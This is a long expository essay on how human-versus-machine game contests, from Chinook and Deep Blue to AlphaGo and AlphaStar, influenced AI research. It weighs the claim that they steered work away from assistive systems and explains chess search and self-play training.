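# How contests between humans and machines shaped which AI capabilities were built

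## The matches, and the claim that they steered AI research

AI researchers have tested their programs against people since the 1950s, first at checkers and chess, later at Go, poker, quiz shows and video games. The matches gave the field its best-known successes. Critics have complained, however, that researchers who measure progress by beating people will get good at building machines that win on their own and will neglect machines that help someone else do well. Whether that happened is partly a historical question and partly a technical one.

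A benchmark is a fixed task with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A human-versus-machine contest is a benchmark that a machine passes by beating a person, usually a champion. A human baseline is the score people get on a benchmark, used as the mark a system has to pass.

Game theorists call a game zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in chess, checkers and Go. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same score and so want the same outcome, like two people carrying a sofa upstairs. Assistance, which here means helping a person reach their own goal rather than doing the task for them, looks much more like a common-payoff game.

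### The matches

In August 1992 Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, played Marion Tinsley, who had lost five games since 1950, in London. According to the university's *Chinook vs. Tinsley*, this was the first time a machine had challenged a human for an official title in a non-trivial game of skill. Tinsley won. According to the university's page on the rematch, held in Boston two years later, the first six games were draws. Tinsley then resigned the match and the title because of ill health, and the organisers declared Chinook the champion.

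| Date | Game | Machine and opponent | Result | Builder or sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1992 | Checkers | Chinook v. Marion Tinsley | Tinsley won 4–2, with 33 draws | University of Alberta; Silicon Graphics |
| August 1994 | Checkers | Chinook v. Marion Tinsley | Six draws, then Tinsley withdrew; title to Chinook | University of Alberta; Silicon Graphics |
| May 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue v. Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5 | IBM |
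| February 2011 | *Jeopardy!* | Watson v. Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter | Watson $77,147, Jennings $24,000, Rutter $21,600 | IBM |
| March 2016 | Go | AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol | AlphaGo won 4–1 | Google DeepMind |
| January 2017 | Two-player poker | Libratus v. four professionals | Libratus won | Carnegie Mellon University |
| January 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar v. two professionals | AlphaStar won 5–0 against each, then lost a live game | DeepMind |
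| April 2019 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five v. the team OG | OpenAI Five won 2–0 | OpenAI |
| July 2019 | Six-player poker | Pluribus v. professionals | Pluribus won | Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook |

In all of these matches, a player or team could do well only at somebody else's expense. This was true even of *Jeopardy!*, where the contestants' combined score can grow, because the prizes depended on who finished ahead of whom. CBS News reported them as $1 million for Watson, which IBM promised to charity, $300,000 for Jennings and $200,000 for Rutter. Dota 2 also involves cooperation, because it pits two teams of five against each other and teammates share the same goal.

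Companies had reasons to pay for these matches that had little to do with research. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that IBM valued the publicity from its 1996 match with Kasparov at more than $250 million. IBM lost that match, which had a prize fund of $500,000. The fund rose to $1.1 million for the 1997 rematch, and more than 300 journalists were accredited for a press room built for 90. Schaeffer led the Chinook project, so he was hardly hostile to such events, but he and Plaat also wrote that beating the chess champion "pales in comparison" with the real-world problems AI researchers were trying to solve.

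The audience's reaction also shaped the choice of the next target. Sceptics had dismissed the chess result because they saw chess as a set of complicated mathematical problems, and IBM's researchers then took on *Jeopardy!*, according to PBS (2011). IBM wanted fame from a win, but it also hoped to sell Watson's question-answering technology to hospitals and call-centre help desks, as the Los Angeles Times' *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale; Ken Jennings welcomes ‘our new computer overlords’* (2011) reported. Anyone who thinks contests led away from assistance has to explain why this plan to get from a contest to something like assistance does not count.

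### The machine as a partner

More than thirty years before Chinook met Tinsley, J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a different aim for computing, a close partnership between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work, such as plotting graphs, testing models against data, retrieving information and running simulations. Licklider wanted the computer involved while a person was still working out what the question was, and fast enough to keep up with the person's thinking. At the time, people usually handed a finished problem to a programmer and waited.

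The evidence for this was thin. Licklider tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, and he admitted that one subject was an inadequate sample. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed that his choice of what to work on depended embarrassingly often on whether the clerical work was feasible.

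Licklider distinguished this partnership from automation, and the distinction is still useful. He wrote that in some large military and industrial systems, the remaining human operators mostly handled whatever had proved infeasible to automate. The designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, so the systems were not built to help their operators.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent, however. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and he already knew of chess-playing and theorem-proving programs that rivalled people in narrow areas. He was arguing for partnership in the interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do militarily significant thinking before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might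 be ten or 500. This makes him slightly awkward to cite as a forerunner of the view that machines that win alone are a wrong turn, since he regarded them as a later stage.

Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, was more definite about what to improve. Engelbart defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He wanted to improve a trained person together with their tools, language and methods of working, and argued that treating these as a single system works better than improving the parts in isolation. In later terms, he was interested in the team score, which is what a person and a system achieve together, rather than the solo score, which is what the system achieves alone.

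Engelbart's illustration is an architect at a screen about three feet across, working with a computer he calls a "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, enters the thickness of the floor slab and walls, and looks at the result from the road above. The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, so the architect can do something about it. Unlike a chess match, this scene has no winner. It also offers no obvious number for a newspaper to print the next day, and that difference may matter as much as any difference in ideals.

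### The steering claim

The steering claim is that contests between humans and machines directed research toward systems that win alone and away from systems that assist people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a founding statement of this claim. Seven of its eight authors listed an affiliation with DeepMind, so the criticism came mostly from researchers at the company that built AlphaGo and AlphaStar.

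They start by arguing that pure conflict is rare. In the simplest strategic situation, two players have two options each. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 of them, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. Adding a third player usually gives some pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the remaining player. Yet the celebrated results in multi-agent AI came from backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all games of pure conflict, which "provide no opportunity for the agents to learn how to cooperate".

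Dafoe and colleagues counted citations to check that they were not just remembering the famous cases. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems by whether the players' interests conflicted, coincided or were mixed. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers, about 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

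This is evidence of a modest tilt. Even in machine learning, some 85–90% of those citations went to something other than pure conflict, and the researchers themselves described the keyword sorting as a rough proxy. Citations also measure what people read and acknowledge, which can differ a good deal from where the salaries and computers went. And the comparison cannot separate the effect of champion matches from the effect of the games themselves, which researchers might have studied without such matches.

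Dafoe and colleagues in fact offer an explanation of the second sort. Two-player zero-sum games are unusually easy to reason about. Suppose a table lists the amount a(i,j) that the first player wins when that player picks option i and the opponent picks option j. The first player wants probabilities x(i) for the options that guarantee the largest possible average winnings v, whatever the opponent does:

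maximise v, subject to Σᵢ x(i)·a(i,j) ≥ v for every j, with the x(i) non-negative and summing to 1.

That is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The opponent's version of the problem gives the same v, so neither player can gain by departing from their solution. If a player has several solutions, each works with any of the opponent's. The table for chess would be far too large to write out, but researchers still know from the guarantee what a good strategy would be. In common-payoff games, the players' solutions may not work together. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both good solutions, but two drivers who choose different ones will crash.

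The complaint in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is therefore narrower than the steering claim. The paper criticises the weight given to zero-sum games, not matches against champions as such. It is also mainly concerned with cooperation among parties with separate interests, such as drivers at a junction or states preparing for a pandemic. It treats a machine that shares its user's goal as an edge case and mostly leaves it to research on human-machine interaction and alignment. The paper grants that work on conflict can be useful elsewhere. For example, counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker research, later improved results in games with mixed motives. In 2020 the paper described the field as already "naturally reorienting" toward common-payoff games such as Hanabi, a card game, and Overcooked, a cooking video game.

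In the University College London thesis *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) also warned that the usual picture of a single learning agent in an environment may be insufficient once such systems interact with people and each other. This support is not very independent, since one of Baumann's two supervisors, Thore Graepel, co-wrote the 2020 paper. Kulveit and colleagues discuss benchmarks in a 2026 position paper.

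### Four claims to test

As it stands the steering claim runs several things together, and someone could accept one and reject the next. It helps to break it up:

1. Contests drew research effort toward themselves (the effort claim).
2. They selected certain methods over others (the selection claim).
3. The skills they trained do not carry over to working with people (the transfer claim).
4. Work on assistance was smaller, or came later, as a result (the displacement claim).

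If contests steered research effort, people and money should have moved when a contest opened or closed, and there is some evidence that they did. Plaat, who chronicled the 1997 chess match with Schaeffer, writes in his textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) that the AI community's attention shifted to Go as the new grand test after the match. Something similar had happened decades earlier, when exaggerated reports that Arthur Samuel's program had "solved" checkers left the impression that the game was finished, and most game research moved to chess. Signs that the effort was small, or that it only moved from one game to another, would count against the claim. Schaeffer and Plaat list five people on the Deep Blue team, plus a grandmaster hired to work full-time, and the quarter of a billion dollars of publicity does not show how much was spent on research.

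The selection claim would be supported by cases where a method spread because it won or was abandoned because it lost. Plaat's history of Go offers a possible example. Generations of researchers had learned to use minimax, which looks ahead through every possible move, until in 2006 a method that deliberately samples only some of the moves turned out to work much better in Go. A method that would have been developed without the contests would count against the claim. Plaat credits faster graphics processors with making it possible, in 2013, for a neural network to learn Atari video games from pixels. That result came from a benchmark rather than a match against a champion, and it later fed into AlphaGo.

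The transfer claim is the one that experiments can settle most directly. An experiment can pair people with a system that excels alone or alongside copies of itself, then compare the results on the same task with those of a system built to work with people. If the first system does clearly worse, that supports the claim; if it does as well or better, that counts against it. Spin-offs are much weaker evidence, because a method can be reused even when a skill doesn't transfer. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's own history of the machine, credits it with benefits for financial modelling, drug development and the training of chess players. Even taken at face value, most of these benefits came from putting hardware and search techniques to new uses, and Deep Blue's skill at chess did not help anyone design a drug. Such spin-offs do, however, count against a sweeping version of the steering claim.

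Much of the complaint about contests depends on that result. If making systems better at winning had also made them better at helping people, the effort spent on contests would also have improved assistance.

The displacement claim is the hardest to establish because it concerns research that did not happen. Good evidence for it would be a laboratory that dropped work on assistance to enter a contest, or funders who rejected partnership projects because the projects had no champion to beat. Evidence against it would be that work on assistance had flourished under another name, or that its progress was slow for a plainer reason, such as the cost of studies with human subjects. Research on Hanabi and Overcooked followed the victories in chess and Go, but this order is weak evidence for the claim, because it would be the same if researchers had started with the games they knew how to solve.

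## How chess tournaments selected deep search

Chess is the best-documented case of contests shaping which AI methods were developed. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) argues that tournaments led computer chess researchers to focus on searching ever deeper, which distracted AI researchers from ideas with wider uses. The title refers to a remark by the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who called chess the drosophila of AI. Geneticists had learned a great deal from drosophila, a fruit fly that is cheap to keep and breeds fast, and AI researchers hoped to learn about thinking from a small, well-defined game. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, recalled in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI* (1990), though, that Kronrod perhaps used the phrase against physicists who resented the computer time he spent on a chess match.

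Ensmenger makes one claim about computer chess and another about AI as a whole, and the evidence for the first is much better.

### Searching everything or searching selectively

Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories described the main options for a chess program before anyone had a working one. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and a 40-move game about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A program therefore has to stop searching well before the end of the game and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's rough formula for this estimate gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for factors such as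 weak pawns and freedom of movement.

A program using what Shannon called a Type A strategy examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and then scores the resulting positions. A Type B program skips moves that look unpromising and follows forcing lines, such as checks and captures, until the position is quiet enough to score sensibly.

Shannon expected a Type A program to be "both slow and a weak player". Looking three moves ahead for each side meant evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes even at a million positions a second. The program would also stop searching at a fixed depth, even halfway through an exchange of queens. People are far more selective. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, which Shannon cites, a chess master considered 44 positions before choosing a move.

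Shannon's case for Type B was practical, although Ensmenger treats the preference for it as a preference for imitating human thought. Shannon wrote that the strategy should suit the computer, which is fast and accurate but bad at recognising things. He thought it should rely on brute calculation more than people do but still be selective, because "a little selection goes a long way".

Both types choose a move by minimax, a rule that assumes the opponent always makes the most damaging reply. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, each with three possible replies. Higher scores are better for White, and the worst scores for the three moves are +1, −7 and −6. The table uses those three scores, and the rest are invented.

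| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst outcome for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +8 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | +5 | −6 |

Black will pick the lowest number in whichever row White chooses, so White should choose A, where the lowest number is +1. In a deeper search, the program works backwards from the final positions in the same way, taking the minimum on Black's turns and the maximum on White's.

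Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has examined all of row A and found that White can get at least +1. In row B, the first reply leads to −7. The other two replies no longer matter, because Black already has a way to make B worse than A. In row C the program has to look at two replies before it can stop, so it scores six positions in total instead of nine. The order makes a big difference, because a program that took the rows in the order B, C, A would have to score all nine.

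If there are b legal moves in every position and the program happens to try the best ones first, a search to depth d needs only

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

end positions instead of b^d, where the brackets mean rounding half the depth up in one term and down in the other. Programmers measure depth in plies, and a ply is one move by one side. With 38 legal moves, the average Ensmenger uses, a search of four plies ends in 38⁴ = 2,085,136 positions. At best, alpha-beta needs 38² + 38² − 1 = 2,887 of them. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the equivalent figures for 40 moves, where 2,560,000 positions fall to 3,199.

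This answers much of Shannon's objection. With 30 legal moves, his search of three moves for each side shrinks to about 54,000 positions at best, which his imagined machine could score in a twentieth of a second. Real programs fall short of the best case because they don't know the best moves in advance, but they still examine far fewer positions than a full search would. Several people had the idea independently in the 1950s, including McCarthy, who later severely criticized what programmers did with it.

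Alpha-beta never changes the move that minimax would choose, but a Type B program that skips a move because it looks bad might miss a queen sacrifice that wins the game. Ensmenger sometimes calls the Type A approach "minimax", but Type B programs used minimax too. The dispute was over whether to search all the moves or a chosen few.

### What the tournaments rewarded

Early programmers mostly sided with Shannon in favoring Type B, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* describes as the more popular approach until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made Type A stronger. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, Monroe Newborn turned a suggestion for a public demonstration of chess computers into a competition with eight entrants in 1970, and it became an annual championship under the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' professional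 society. Chess 4.0, a Northwestern University program that combined minimax with alpha-beta, was champion in 1973. According to Ensmenger, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B after Chess 4.0's success.

His dates are inconsistent, which matters for the claim that the championships steered research. Elsewhere in the same article he writes that minimax had driven out every rival in competitions by the end of the 1960s. If so, the ACM championships could hardly have caused its success, because they had not started. McCarthy also dated the end of selective pruning to about 1969, and credited it to David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the Northwestern programs. The accounts are reasonably consistent if Slate and Atkin made the change for their own reasons and everyone else then saw from the championships that it worked.

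One advantage chess had over other AI problems as a showcase was an official rating scale. By the 1960s the US Chess Federation had adopted the Elo system, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player who is 100 points ahead should score about 64 per cent. Programmers who entered their programs in tournaments got a rating they could compare with the previous year's and with those of human players. Researchers in natural language or deductive reasoning had nothing like this. Ensmenger thinks this mattered a lot in the 1970s, when the Lighthill Report, a harsh British review of AI, had led to funding cuts and the field badly needed to show progress.

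Type A programs also got better whenever computers did. Ensmenger writes that their performance "scaled linearly" with processing power, which is wrong if performance means playing strength. Even with ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 38. *Computer Chess*, an article published in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's a few years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, put the value of an extra ply at up to 250 rating points for weaker programs and about 100 above master level. On those figures, a machine a thousand times faster searches nearly four plies deeper and gains roughly 400 points. Strength therefore grew with the logarithm of speed. But computer speed grew exponentially, so ratings rose almost linearly over time, by about 40 points a year. Ensmenger's argument still holds because it depends only on steady annual progress.

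Type A was also convenient because programmers could adjust the scoring formula without breaking the rest of the program, and the basic search took very little code. Thousands of amateurs could therefore work on the same approach. Peter Jennings's Microchess of 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes, and versions of it for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies.

Search could even make up for missing knowledge. *Computer chess history* (Friedel, 2017) describes a 1978 game against a strong human master in which a program running on the most powerful computer of the day evaluated its position as lost, but still held the draw by calculating. A draw earns half a point in a tournament, regardless of what the program understood about the endgame. But the game would have revealed very little about how people think, and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had championed chess as a subject for AI in the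 1950s, had wanted programs to make good moves for the right reasons.

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin created the Fredkin Prize, which offered $100,000 for the first program to beat the reigning world champion and smaller awards for earlier milestones. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories won $5,000 for Belle, the first machine to reach master level. Five Carnegie Mellon students won $10,000 in 1989 for Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. In July 1997 the Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* that Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane would split the top award.

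Ensmenger says the prize accelerated a narrow focus on beating people. But it came too late to determine the method, because programmers had nearly abandoned Type B years earlier. It is also unclear how much the money mattered. Dr. Dobb's reported Campbell's estimate that Deep Blue would cost IBM about $1 million and concluded that the prize had not been much of an incentive. For students, $10,000 and some publicity may have mattered more.

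### Deep Blue

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Hsu recalls that his first goal for Deep Thought was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. By 1997 Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips, 16 for each of its 30 processors. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, while de Groot's master had examined 44 positions over a whole move.

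Ensmenger gives two figures for how far ahead Deep Blue looked, an average of 17 to 18 plies and "six to eight moves". Hsu gives the time control for the match as about three minutes a move, enough for some 36 billion positions. With 38 legal moves and perfect pruning, a full search needs about 6 billion end positions for 12 plies and 117 billion for 13. Deep Blue could therefore search every line to roughly 12 plies, or six moves by each side. A full search of 17 plies would have taken nearly ten days. The larger figure makes sense only if it includes selected lines that the machine searched further than the rest.

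Deep Blue searched some lines further than others, so it was less of a pure Type A machine than its reputation suggests. Hsu and Campbell had already published singular extensions, a method for adding selectivity to brute-force search. McCarthy heard that Deep Blue also skipped some moves deep in the search. In effect, the winning programs kept the first half of Shannon's Type B, searching until the position is quiet, and dropped most of the second.

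Deep Blue also contained much chess knowledge. In slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, the team called chip speed "secondary" and listed the aim of building in every evaluation term found in chess books. Hsu had been wary of expert advice a few years earlier. In Levinson, Hsu and colleagues' *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (1991), a set of statements for a conference panel, he reported that several rounds of changes by strong players had done little to improve Deep Thought's scoring and had sometimes made it worse. Although his laboratory had the fastest chess hardware, he suggested a form of machine learning in which people would name the features that matter, such as isolated pawns, and statistics from recorded games would set the weights.

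IBM dismantled Deep Blue immediately after the 1997 match. Ensmenger writes that it had played only six games. This leaves out the 1996 match, which Kasparov won, but six games against one opponent is a thin record for the version that beat him. Ensmenger also complains that IBM never explained to researchers' satisfaction how the machine worked, and he suspects that competition and cash prizes encouraged secrecy. Hsu's article on the chips partly answers this complaint. Still, other researchers could not run the machine again, vary its parts or try it against different players, as scientists normally want to do with an experimental instrument.

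### The complaints from inside

The most damaging criticism came from people who had built chess programs or been among their leading promoters. A month after Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy wrote in *AI as Sport* (1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy named three things that human players do and tournament programs did not. People discard most moves without analysing them. They also recognise that a move is bad for the same reason as one they have already rejected, whereas programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. Early programs had used both of these methods, but their successors gave them up. Third, people divide the board into regions, think about each and then consider how they interact. McCarthy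 imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but that the programs could not search deeply because there would be too many moves.

He conceded that dropping the first had made programs stronger, because early programs sometimes discarded good moves. This weakens the case against tournaments, because any fair test of chess strength would have favoured the same change, including one that a lone researcher ran in private. The tournaments contributed the choice of strength as the measure. A prize for playing well with very little computation, or for explaining moves in a way useful to students, would have favoured different programs.

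McCarthy proposed severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical personal computers, and tournaments in which human players could use machines to check their analysis. David Wilkins, another member of the 1991 panel, favoured an event where programs learned the rules of a new game only at the start of the match, so nobody could spend years tuning a program for it. Both men blamed the rules of the existing contests rather than competition itself.

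In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), McCarthy observed that the tournament schedule encouraged people to plan only one to three years ahead, and that sport and commerce both gave them reasons to keep improvements obscure or secret. On the panel, Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote Chinook, called most of the work "engineering, not science". He said that because faster programs won more games, people worked on making a move generator 10 per cent faster and neglected long projects such as programs that learn.

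Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) had already described the field's past as one of "engineering passing as science", misspent effort and results of little use elsewhere. Both were competitors themselves, and Mikhail Donskoy had worked on Kaissa, the Soviet champion program. Ensmenger quotes their regret that the field had received "such a powerful idea so early" in its development. But they also saw signs that the field was recovering some of its scientific standing.

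In 1991 Schaeffer expected conventional chess methods to be inadequate against the world champion "for a long time to come", but they succeeded within six years. The critics were right that brute force had crowded out other work, though some underestimated how successful it would be at chess. Levinson and colleagues acknowledged that chess had proved too hard for many of the AI techniques people had tried on it, even as Robert Levinson complained that brute force was so successful that little else got a trial.

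Another panellist, Tony Marsland, saw the championships as a 20-year series of experiments that had shown which methods worked. He thought AI would benefit from more direct competition, for example between theorem provers or translation systems. But he pointed out that in 15 years nobody had significantly improved the method of reasoning by analogy, or even tried a simple form of it in a serious chess program. The championships therefore provided little evidence about whether it could work.

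A defeat could also give researchers a reason to look for something better than existing brute-force search. After Chinook lost to Marion Tinsley in 1992, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that the brute-force techniques of the time would not be enough to beat human champions at games as complex as checkers.

### How much of AI was chess?

Ensmenger concludes more broadly that deep search came to dominate AI research in the mid-twentieth century and overshadowed other problems and techniques. He cites hundreds of academic papers on computer chess, thousands of programs and millions of games. These numbers show that computer chess was an active hobby and research field, but they don't measure its share of AI research, and he doesn't give the proportion of researchers or budgets devoted to it.

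AI researchers of the period described computer chess as a small field with little funding. Donskoy and Schaeffer wrote in 1989 that chess had fallen from a prominent place in AI to a "peripheral area". Wilkins remarked on how many results chess had produced "considering the lack of funding". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. When a Dr. Dobb's writer asked him about the prediction in the 1960s, he said he had assumed more AI researchers would take up the problem. McCarthy told a story about a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, who accepted that a student's chess thesis was scientifically worthwhile but asked the student not to acknowledge the agency's support.

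During the 1980s, much of the money in AI went to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists such as doctors or engineers. These systems relied on knowledge while chess programmers were focusing on search, so chess probably did not set the direction of the whole field. Investors were also funding AI that assisted people while chess programs were rising in the ratings, since many expert systems were meant to advise human professionals.

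Ensmenger is more convincing about how AI looked to outsiders. Chess appeared on the covers of AI textbooks and in most arguments about whether machines could think, and the public saw Kasparov lose. This prominence makes it easy to overestimate how much AI research was about chess.

Schaeffer and Wilkins both named iterative deepening as a contribution of search research to other fields. In this technique, a program searches to depth one, then two, then three, and uses each result to decide which moves to try first in the next round. It works on many search problems outside games. Wilkins also listed chunking, the grouping of details into larger units, and methods for enumerating every position in a database. The Dr. Dobb's article, however, predicted little benefit for robotics or expert systems.

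Some of the most useful chess research had nothing to do with winning tournaments. Barbara Liskov, then Barbara Huberman, wrote a thesis under McCarthy in 1968 on certain endgames. According to McCarthy, she showed that chess books teach readers to tell whether one position is better than another, rather than an actual procedure for winning these endgames. McCarthy thought AI needed comparisons of that kind. In the early 1980s Ross Quinlan used chess endgames to develop methods for learning classification rules from examples, an early form of the decision trees later used throughout machine learning.

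Ensmenger also wrote that computer chess had "no second act", unlike fruit-fly genetics, which revived when researchers brought wild flies into the laboratory. The best Go programs at the time played at the level of an advanced amateur, and he reported the hope that Go would be a better subject because brute force would not work on it. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol a few years later. Its successor AlphaZero then learned chess from the rules alone, and Kasparov wrote in a 2018 editorial that his defeat had not ended chess's role as "a laboratory of cognition".

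## Why training by self-play produces champions and poor partners

AlphaZero learned chess by self-play, in which a system trains by playing with or against copies of itself. IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon used this method in 1992, more than twenty years before the Go matches, as DeepMind recounts in *AlphaStar* (2019). Self-play suits chess and Go because of a theorem about two-player zero-sum games. The theorem doesn't cover games in which the players share a score. In those games, self-play can produce a system that plays very well with its own copies and badly with anyone else.

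### Training without people

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games. It began with a neural network set at random, which takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that goes roughly like this:

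1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it simulates 1,600 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have done well so far or that it has hardly tried.
2. This search produces its own probabilities for the moves, usually better than the network's first guess, and the program picks a move from them.
3. At the end of the game, the program stores each position with the search's probabilities and the eventual winner.
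4. Training adjusts the network to bring its guesses closer to the search's probabilities and its forecasts closer to the results. The improved network then plays the next games.

The adjustment in step 4 makes this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a)·log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the forecast, π(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the search and the network give to move a, and the last term keeps the network's settings θ from growing too large. No human takes part in the training loop. The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so the learner always has an even match.

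After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves and the results of their games, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero didn't need to predict people as accurately to win at Go, but a program that had to anticipate a person's next move in order to help would need that accuracy.

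AlphaZero applied a more general version of the loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 of Google's custom AI chips just to generate the games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a conventional champion program, after four hours of training, and later played it 100 times without losing. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers had largely abandoned the selective search that Shannon recommended, but it came back once a network could learn which moves to skip.

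### Dota 2 and StarCraft

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, chose its actions directly from a network, without search. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it played against its latest version in 80 per cent of training games and against older versions in the rest. The training reward counted kills and resources as well as wins, and subtracted whatever the other team earned to keep the game zero-sum. OpenAI (2019) reported that the system played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months.

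OpenAI Five used five copies of one network to control the five heroes on a team. It learned teamwork, but its only teammates in training were copies of itself. OpenAI found that it could also play alongside people to some extent.

StarCraft II showed that plain self-play can cycle through strategies without improving. In DeepMind's example of rock-paper-scissors, a system that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, beating its previous version each time. Fictitious self-play deals with this by training against a mixture of all past versions, but DeepMind found that even this did not produce strong StarCraft players.

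*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* instead used a league of 12 learning agents. Three main agents, one for each playable race, trained to beat every opponent. Three others trained only to beat the current main agents, and the remaining six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. DeepMind compares these "exploiters" to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws.

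All the agents started by imitating human games, which alone was enough to outrank 84 per cent of players. After league training, AlphaStar outranked 99.8 per cent. In a smaller comparison, plain self-play achieved almost as high a rating as a mixture of self-play and past opponents, but it led to more forgetting. Its worst win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for methods that kept old opponents in training.

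| System | Human games in training | Opponents in training | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Its best version so far | 4.9 million games in 3 days; 29 million in 40 days for a larger network |
| AlphaZero | None | Its latest version | 700,000 training steps per game; 5,000 chips generating games |
| OpenAI Five | None | Its latest version (80%) and older ones (20%) | About 45,000 years of play in 10 months |
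| AlphaStar | Yes, as a starting point and a continuing guide | A league of almost 900 past and present players | 44 days, with 32 chips for each of 12 agents |

### The minimax guarantee

It isn't obvious that practice against oneself should prepare a player for strangers. In two-player zero-sum games, the minimax theorem explains why it can. Let μ and ν be the two players' strategies, which may involve chance, and let R(μ, ν) be the first player's average winnings. The theorem, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is

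max_μ min_ν R(μ, ν) = min_ν max_μ R(μ, ν).

Both sides equal v, the best average that the first player can guarantee, also known as the value of the game.

A pair of strategies (μ*, ν*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone:

R(μ, ν*) ≤ R(μ*, ν*) ≤ R(μ*, ν) for every μ and ν.

The middle term is v, so the right-hand inequality means that a first player who uses μ* will average at least v against any opponent, including ones unlike anything in training.

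Now suppose that two laboratories train separately and find different equilibria, (μ₁, ν₁) and (μ₂, ν₂). Applying the definition four times gives

R(μ₁, ν₁) ≤ R(μ₁, ν₂) ≤ R(μ₂, ν₂) ≤ R(μ₂, ν₁) ≤ R(μ₁, ν₁).

The first and last steps hold because (μ₁, ν₁) is an equilibrium, and the middle two hold because (μ₂, ν₂) is. The chain starts and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal. One laboratory's μ₁ therefore gets v against the other's ν₂, and these two strategies also form an equilibrium. Game theorists call such strategies interchangeable.

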